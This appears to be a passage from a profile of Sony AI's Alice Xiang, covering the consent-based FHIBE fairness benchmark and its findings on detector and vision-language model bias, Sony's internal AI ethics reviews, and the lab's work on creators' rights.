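FACET, which Meta released in 2023, is a fairness dataset of about 32,000 images with labels for apparent skin tone. The team used FACET and FHIBE to test software that detects people, and got opposite results for skin tone. One model, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.81 for the lightest skin and 0.79 for the darkest on FACET, but 0.88 and 0.92 on FHIBE. A developer with only one of these datasets would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whom the model serves worse.

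To find the reason for the gap, the team used FHIBE's labels to predict the model's score on each image. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked the labels by how much they helped the prediction. A single tree then showed whether each label raised or lowered the score. The model did better on images where more points on a person's body were visible. Among images with many visible points, the team found no statistically significant difference between skin tones, so hidden limbs, rather than skin tone, probably caused most of the gap.

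This shows why a benchmark needs more than demographic labels, but it does not fully settle the conflict. The check covered only one of the four models, and a smaller set of images makes any real difference harder to detect. The analysis also explains FHIBE's gap but not FACET's. Skin tone was hard to label. When the team's specialists relabelled a sample of images, their agreement with the original labels was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.9 or more for body points and outlines. In the supplement, Xiang and her co-authors acknowledge that their data are observational and cannot prove the cause of every gap.

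### Stereotypes in models that link images and words

The team also tested two general-purpose models. One was OpenAI's CLIP, which measures how well a caption fits an image. The researchers gave it 16 captions, four each for the labels female, male, gender-neutral and unspecified (such as "A photo of a person"). CLIP chose an unspecified caption for 69% of "he/him" subjects but only 38% of "she/her" subjects, which the team takes as a sign that the model treats men as the default kind of person. It also often got the gender wrong when someone's hair did not fit the stereotype, such as a man with long hair.

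CLIP linked people of African ancestry with the outdoors, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural places. The evidence for the first link is stronger because FHIBE records whether each photo was taken indoors. When the researchers blacked out the person, CLIP became better at recognising indoor scenes. The person's presence had made it less accurate, especially when that person had African ancestry. FHIBE has no label for rural or urban settings, so some of the second link could reflect where people took their photos.

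BLIP-2 answers questions about images. When Xiang's team asked why a person was likable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". Asked about a person's job, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", and these answers followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. The team also asked, "What is this person convicted of?" The model should decline to answer, but it gave an answer for 36% of the images. Its answers more often contained words from the team's list of toxic terms, such as "murder" and "theft", when the subject had darker skin, African or Asian ancestry, or "he/him" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues say that nobody should use a model to judge character from a photo, and that they asked these questions only to expose BLIP-2's bias.

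CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. But the problem persists. *Melange* (2026) tested newer kinds of multimodal model on 126,400 synthetic images, and about three-quarters of the models' biased answers matched the human stereotype. That figure does not measure how often the models gave biased answers.

### Who and what is missing

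FHIBE covers Africa far better than earlier datasets do, but it has few images from Europe or Latin America. The table shows where each dataset's images come from and how varied they look.

| Dataset | Consent | Africa | Asia and Oceania | Europe | Latin America and Caribbean | North America | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Yes | 44.7% | 40.6% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 69.6 |
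| Casual Conversations v1 | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 28.7 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Yes | 0% | 49.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 7.7% | 41.9 |
| FACET | No | 2.8% | 36.2% | 49.8% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 93.5 |
| COCO | No | 3.0% | 11.4% | 34.2% | 3.1% | 48.3% | 86.2 |
| MIAP | No | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.2% | 5.0% | 42.8% | 151.2 |

The Vendi score estimates how many truly different images a dataset contains. The researchers use a neural network to compute how similar every pair of images is. They put these similarities in a matrix, divide it by the number of images and find its eigenvalues, *λ*. In its standard form the score is

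exp(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*)

A hundred copies of one photo would score 1, and a hundred photos with nothing in common would score 100.

FHIBE does better than the other consent-based sets in the table but worse than the scraped and licensed ones. People who submit photos of themselves tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which makes them easy to detect. The detector DETR scored 0.94 to 0.97 across skin tones on FHIBE, against 0.81 to 0.83 on FACET. A model that passes on FHIBE could still fail on a crowded street. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say future work should close the gap.

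The team aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronoun and ancestry, but young people were much easier to recruit. People aged 18 to 29 appear in 6,057 images and those aged 60 or over in 484. The team also split the dataset by age, pronoun, detailed ancestry and skin tone into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. FHIBE includes no children. Xiang told AIhub that including them would have made the dataset more useful but raised difficult questions of privacy and rights.

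### Fraud and withdrawal

Paying people gave some of them a reason to cheat. The recruiting companies offered more for groups that were hard to find, such as older people, and minimum wages are higher in rich countries, so someone could earn more by sending in a stranger's photo from the web. The images that the team removed as suspicious more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The team can only guess at the motive, but this pattern fits its guess. The removals further shrank the dataset's smallest groups.

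To estimate how much fraud remained, the researchers searched the web for photos of 400 of the 2,017 people left at that stage. They found photos of 14 people (3.5%) and removed those people from the dataset. If the same rate holds for the rest, the public dataset contains roughly 55 more people whose photos are online. Some may have posted the pictures themselves, but others may never have heard of FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues say the risk of fraud makes the right to withdraw more important, though that right is little help to people who don't know their photos are in the dataset.

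When a participant withdraws, Sony checks their identity, deletes their data and tries to replace each image with one of a similar person. It then releases a new version and emails every user to delete the old one. Sony promises in the datasheet to do this within 30 days for as long as FHIBE is available. But it does not track what users do with their copies, so it has to trust them to comply. Participants also agreed that withdrawing would not affect software or publications that others had already produced from their data.

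Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) describes the dataset as "built to evolve". In June 2026, Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* still gave the total as 10,318 images. Sony tries to replace any images it deletes, so the unchanged total does not show whether anyone has withdrawn.

### What it cost

The 28,703 photos cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. The total of $758,500 works out to roughly $74 for each of the 10,318 images released. That excludes the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

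A larger project would spread the fixed costs over more images, but it would still have to buy photos and reject many of them. FHIBE's collection costs alone come to about $30 per released image. At that rate, a billion images, the scale Apple reported for Face ID, would cost $30 billion. FHIBE therefore shows that a large company can afford a consent-based test set, but not that anyone can afford to train a leading model this way.

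Xiang called FHIBE "a proof of concept" in the interview and said that others could now copy its methods instead of inventing their own. She hopes that developers will learn to train on smaller datasets while collectors learn to build larger ones with consent, so that the two can "meet in the middle". Xiang and her colleagues expect later projects to cost much less, though FHIBE provides no evidence of how much less.

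### Reception and use

FHIBE tests models, and the team reviewed other datasets separately. Some early coverage misunderstood this. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reported that no company's dataset had fully met Sony's benchmarks. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* pointed out that Meta had released FACET two years earlier. FACET has three times as many images, but Meta did not get consent from the people in them.

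A month after the release, Xiang said that several Sony teams were already checking their models with FHIBE and that many outside institutions had downloaded it. Yet researchers have kept using older images. In March 2026, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested face verification in nine newer models with two older datasets. One was IJB-C, which Xiang and colleagues had left out of their comparisons because it was discontinued. Three months later, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) added ethnicity labels to 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a face-detection dataset in which white people are over-represented. Its creators assigned these labels themselves, a practice that FHIBE's self-reported attributes were meant to replace.

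## Governing AI across Sony and arguing in public, 2020 to 2026

While her lab was building FHIBE, Xiang also ran AI governance at Sony, meaning the policies, reviews and responsibilities by which the company decides how staff may build and use AI. The lab belongs to Sony AI and publishes its findings, while the governance team works for the parent company, Sony Group, mostly out of public view.

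### From guidelines to compulsory reviews

Sony already had AI Ethics Guidelines when Xiang arrived. It released them in September 2018, according to slides that Sony Group prepared for a Japanese ministry. They apply to every executive and employee who uses or researches AI. The Japanese electronics industry association, JEITA (2026), lists their seven headings, which cover creative lifestyles and a better society, dialogue with stakeholders, trustworthy products, privacy, fairness, transparency, and the development of AI together with continuing education.

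An engineer cannot use principles this general to decide whether a particular camera is ready to sell. In 2019 Sony set up an AI Ethics Committee and adopted a policy of assessing all its AI products. The plan became widely known in December 2020, when Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical* (2020) reported that screening would start as early as spring 2021 and that Sony would improve an ethically deficient product or halt its development. The products it mentioned included Aibo, a robot dog that can recognise up to 100 faces and keeps learning through the cloud.

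Sony made the assessment a compulsory part of quality management for its electronics in July 2021, according to ESG News' *Sony Group Holds Fifth Sustainability Briefing* (2022). That year Sony also opened an AI Ethics Office to give the whole group specialist advice. Xiang led the office and presented its work at the September 2022 briefing.

Sony had adopted the guidelines, formed the committee and decided to review every AI product before she joined. She told Sony AI that she began by creating the research lab and that her job quickly grew to include governance. She developed the policies and procedures that put the guidelines into practice.

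### How a review works

Sony Group outlined its AI review process in 2023 slides for Japan's Cabinet Office. Reviewers assess a product from planning through development to mass production and sale. They look for problems specific to AI, including the quality of the AI, and coordinate their work with Sony's existing checks on legal compliance, privacy, security and human rights. The business divisions have their own assessors, who take a training course for the task.

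Sony calls this "AI Ethics by Design". Xiang told IEEE Spectrum that Sony's own evaluations had shown that many problems are hard to fix at the end of development because they begin with data collection. For example, a team planning a home camera can order suitable test images if it asks at the outset whose faces the camera must detect. If it waits until a month before launch, it may have to choose between delaying the camera and releasing one that works badly for some customers.

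The AI Ethics Office also acts as secretariat to the AI Ethics Committee. Sony's chief executive names the committee's chair, who appoints the members, whom ESG News describes as senior executives. The committee considers in advance whether a use of AI fits the guidelines, and offers recommendations and support. Nikkei reported that Sony would halt deficient products, which suggests a stronger power, but the slides don't mention a veto.

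Sony says it carried out more than 100 assessments in 2022, or about two a week. It does not name the assessed products or say how many it changed, delayed or stopped, so the total does not show how often reviewers objected. The slides also describe electronics as the first step, with finance and entertainment to follow, so the 2022 figure offers little information about games, music or film.

Sony was still debating how much to reveal when Xiang spoke to Fortune for *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* (Vanian, 2021). The article noted that Google had recently ousted the researcher Timnit Gebru after she wrote a critical paper. Xiang did not want to have to publicly "point a finger at someone" over an unethical product. Sony could publish totals and still protect its teams, though there is a reasonable case for discretion because product teams may hide problems from an office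 that publishes them.

### From AI ethics to AI governance

By 2025 Sony was using AI well beyond the products it sells. An article by Sony staff in New Breeze (2025) describes "Enterprise LLM", an internal chat application that had 50,000 active users across 210 group companies on 1 August 2025. The AI ethics department helped set its rules, along with the security, privacy and legal departments. A review designed for cameras would not stop an employee from pasting an unreleased film script into the wrong chatbot, so a company also needs rules for everyday use of AI.

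Xiang's title changed at about this time from Global Head of AI Ethics to Global Head of AI Governance. Sony AI still used the old title on 11 December 2025, when it announced that *Nature* had named her one of its "Ones to Watch" for 2026. By 10 March 2026 she had the new one, which appears in MIT Sloan Management Review's podcast interview *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026). In it, she discussed why governance, and not just principles, had become the main challenge as AI entered more products and workflows. The guidelines still have "ethics" in their name.

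Differences between countries' laws add to the work of governing AI at Sony. Xiang discussed how the company handles them in Partnership on AI's *Navigating AI Policies Across Regions* (2023), an April talk for the organization's members. In 2024 she told Sony AI that considering ethics during development had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a requirement, and that companies now had to reconcile the rules of different jurisdictions. Her lab had faced this problem when it excluded residents of four American states from FHIBE.

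According to her speaker biography for World AI Cannes, Xiang was also a General Chair of the 2022 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading venue for research on these subjects.

### AI as a mirror

Xiang published the essay *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* in the winter 2024 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She argues that AI reflects the patterns of the society that produced its data and the views of the people who built it. She therefore thinks it misses the point to ask whether an automated system is more biased than the human it replaces, as people often do when defending or attacking such systems. She compares this to asking whether someone is more beautiful than their reflection. She would rather ask what the reflection reveals and how to make AI fairer.

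The essay won a Future of Privacy Forum award for work relevant to policymakers (Sony AI, 2025). Its argument is useful for rebutting the claim that a system must be neutral because no human made the decision.

AI models can exaggerate the biases in their training data as well as reflect them. If women make up 60% of the people doing laundry in a set of training photos, a model that has learned to link laundry with women might label 70% of the people in similar new photos as women. Xiang's lab studied this effect in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2023), led by Dora Zhao. Xiang accepts that models add biases of their own, and told Sony AI that in a perfectly fair society these would be the only biases developers had to worry about. She also doubts that anyone will find a solution to every bias, partly because people disagree about what counts as bias.

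The comparison with humans is also harder to avoid than the metaphor suggests. A court deciding whether to use a risk score has to compare it with the judges who would otherwise decide alone. Even if both reflect the same unequal society, using one may lead to fewer people being wrongly detained. Xiang's question is better for someone designing a system, but an official deciding whether to adopt it still needs to know how it compares with human decision-makers.

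### Why companies still scrape

Xiang has also argued for consent to a general audience, including in op-eds for *Fortune* and *TIME*. She gave her most detailed recent account of why companies resist it in a 2026 interview with AI Magazine. She said that people scrutinise what AI produces because they can see it, but the problems usually begin in the training data. She had made a similar point to IEEE Spectrum, listing consent, privacy, fairness and intellectual property as issues rooted in data collection. She also told the magazine that many AI researchers are poorly equipped to handle these issues because they may never have studied them.

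Xiang told AI Magazine that companies keep scraping because it is "inexpensive and familiar". She identified two barriers to change. One is the effort involved, since FHIBE needed lawyers, privacy specialists, engineers, IT staff and quality checkers, which can overwhelm a company used to releasing software quickly. The other is that images collected with consent tend to look more alike than images from the web. Xiang calls this a "perceived trade-off" and, according to AI Magazine, attributes it to a lack of infrastructure and investment, not to technical limits.

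FHIBE's lower variety score suggests that the trade-off currently exists, though paying people to take pictures in more places and from farther away could reduce it.

Scraped datasets also have gaps. *Flickr Africa* (2023), led by Keziah Naggita with Xiang as last author, examined photos of people that a developer might collect from Flickr and found that visitors from elsewhere had taken a substantial number of the African images. Even a dataset with many kinds of scene can show a continent largely as outsiders see it.

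Xiang also told AI Magazine that ethical data practices build trust, reduce legal risk and improve models by making the data more representative and better labelled. The lawsuits over IBM's face dataset make the claim about legal risk plausible. FHIBE does not provide comparable evidence that models improve, because developers may use it to test models but generally not to train them. Testing that claim would require training similar models on scraped and consent-based data and comparing the results.

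In the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, she also discussed "data nihilism", the attitude that people must give up their rights over data if they want capable AI. FHIBE is good evidence against the claim that consent is impossible, but it is less persuasive to a company that says its competitors will not pay for consent. Such a company would probably change only if the law or its customers made scraping more expensive.

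### Synthetic data and the turn to creators

By 2026 Sony AI described Xiang's lab as working on responsible AI for creative industries and the protection of creators' rights. The lab had earlier focused on images of people, though it had begun to study voices. *Not My Voice!* (2024), by Wiebke Hutiri, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, classifies the harms of software that generates speech. One such harm is swatting, in which a caller uses a synthetic voice to get armed police sent to an innocent person's home.

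The classification depends partly on how the technology affects someone. A person may be the subject of a fake voice, interact with one, be harmed by someone else's use of one, or be left out because a system cannot produce their way of speaking. An actor whose voice a studio clones without asking belongs to the first group. The actor's complaint is similar to that of someone whose face was scraped into a dataset, but the actor also earns a living from the voice.

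The lab has also tried to improve training data without collecting much more of it. Two 2024 papers with Xiang as last author dealt with misleading patterns that models learn, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga led one, on a method for reducing such errors without group labels, which companies often lack. Yusuke Hirota led the other, on using an image generator to repaint parts of photos so that a person's gender, for example, no longer predicts what else is in the picture.

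GenDataAgent, which Sony AI lists as an ICLR 2026 paper, generates additional images while a model is being fine-tuned. Zhiteng Li is the first of six authors and Xiang is the last. Developers often fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If they have too few photos, they can add synthetic ones, but earlier methods sampled these evenly, so many covered cases the model already handled well. GenDataAgent works in rounds, choosing new images to suit the task and the model's current weaknesses.

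It finds those weaknesses by looking for training examples whose gradients vary a lot. A gradient is the change to the model's internal settings that would most quickly reduce its error on an example. For one setting, if the gradient takes the values *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>K</sub> at *K* points in training, with an average of *ḡ*, its variance is

(1/*K*) × Σ(*g*<sub>k</sub> − *ḡ*)²

An example that pushes the setting by 2, −2, 2 and −2 has a variance of 4. Its pushes keep reversing direction, so similar synthetic images may help. An example that pushes the setting by 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0 has a variance of 0.0025, and more images like it would probably add little.

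This could help Xiang's case for consent, because a developer who needs fewer real photos can more easily afford to pay for them. But the image generator was also trained on people's pictures, and if its makers scraped those, GenDataAgent still relies on images used without consent. GenDataAgent is a general tool for improving image models and does not by itself protect artists.

### Tracing music and "Protective AI"

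Sony AI's most direct published work on creators' rights is by researchers other than Xiang. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator’s Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) describes three music papers by Joan Serrà, Yuki Mitsufuji and colleagues.

In one paper, the team tried to identify which songs most influenced a piece of AI-generated music. They trained a music generator on 115,000 tracks, used "unlearning" methods to make it forget particular pieces, and measured how its behaviour changed. A large change suggests a strong influence. These measurements could one day help divide payments among musicians, though someone would still have to decide how much to pay for a given degree of influence. The method also requires access to the model's inner workings, so a musician could not use it on a company's private model without the company's help.

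Another paper compares segments of about 20 seconds to recognise different versions of the same piece. The third tests audio watermarks, hidden signals that identify a recording. None of the watermarks survived compression by one AI-based audio codec, which is a serious problem for using them to track music.

A separate Sony project, "Protective AI", is meant to prevent AI-generated copies of protected work and help rights holders get paid, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Gizmodo's *Sony Wants to Defeat Ghibli AI Slop*. Sony reportedly trained the technology on material from the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, so the project also raises a question about Sony's own use of creative work. The technology was still in research and development, and Sony had not decided how to use it.

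Gizmodo does not report whether Studio Ghibli agreed to this. The project fits Xiang's standard if the studio did agree. Otherwise, Sony could argue that a detector has to be trained on the work it protects, much as FHIBE's licence lets users train tools that detect or reduce bias. But the people in FHIBE agreed to that exception before they sent in their photos. Sony's description of its music research similarly calls the 115,000 tracks an internal dataset without explaining whether the musicians had agreed to this use. Neither report names Xiang as having worked on or approved the project it describes.

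### Working for a rights holder

Xiang, who works in both research and compliance, told Sony AI that the close connection between the two makes it easier to turn findings into guidance for the company. An academic who publishes a checklist lacks her power to get a company to use it. Her compliance work can also inform her research, as it did when she learned from product reviews how many problems begin with data collection.

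The same arrangement limits what outsiders can learn. Xiang's team assesses products for its own employer, and Sony executives make up the committee above it. Her lab publishes detailed criticism of systems from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Sony has released nothing comparable about its own products. She told Vanian that Sony was acting early and voluntarily because it wanted to stay competitive, and the Cabinet Office slides list competitive advantage among the aims of Sony's AI ethics work. This competitive motive gives Sony reason to take the work seriously, but also to keep embarrassing results private.

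Sony has a large financial interest in creators' rights. Sony Group's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual securities report, gives these sales to outside customers for the year to March 2026.

| Business | Sales (trillion yen) | Share of group sales |
|---|---|---|
| Games, including consoles | 4.57 | 37% |
| Music | 2.09 | 17% |
| Film and television | 1.49 | 12% |
| Whole group | 12.48 | 100% |

The report warns that generative AI makes it harder to protect copyrighted work from piracy and imitation, and says the music business will look for new income from licensing. If AI developers had to get permission and pay for training data, Sony could be among the companies they paid.

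This does not make Xiang's position insincere. She wrote about consent for images of faces years before her lab turned to creators, and following that principle for face images cost Sony money. Sony's interests are also mixed. It uses AI tools in its game studios and is testing generative AI with the entertainment company Bandai Namco to speed up video production. Looser rules on training data could make such tools cheaper.

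A harder problem arises when a creator and a rights holder want different things. In FHIBE, the person in the photo gave consent and received the payment. In music or film, a company may own the rights and can then license a work for AI training even if the artist objects, and the artist's share depends on an earlier contract. A rule that requires only the owner's permission would protect Sony but would not necessarily give the singer or animator a choice. Sony would also have to ask the artists for consent to apply FHIBE's standard to creative work.
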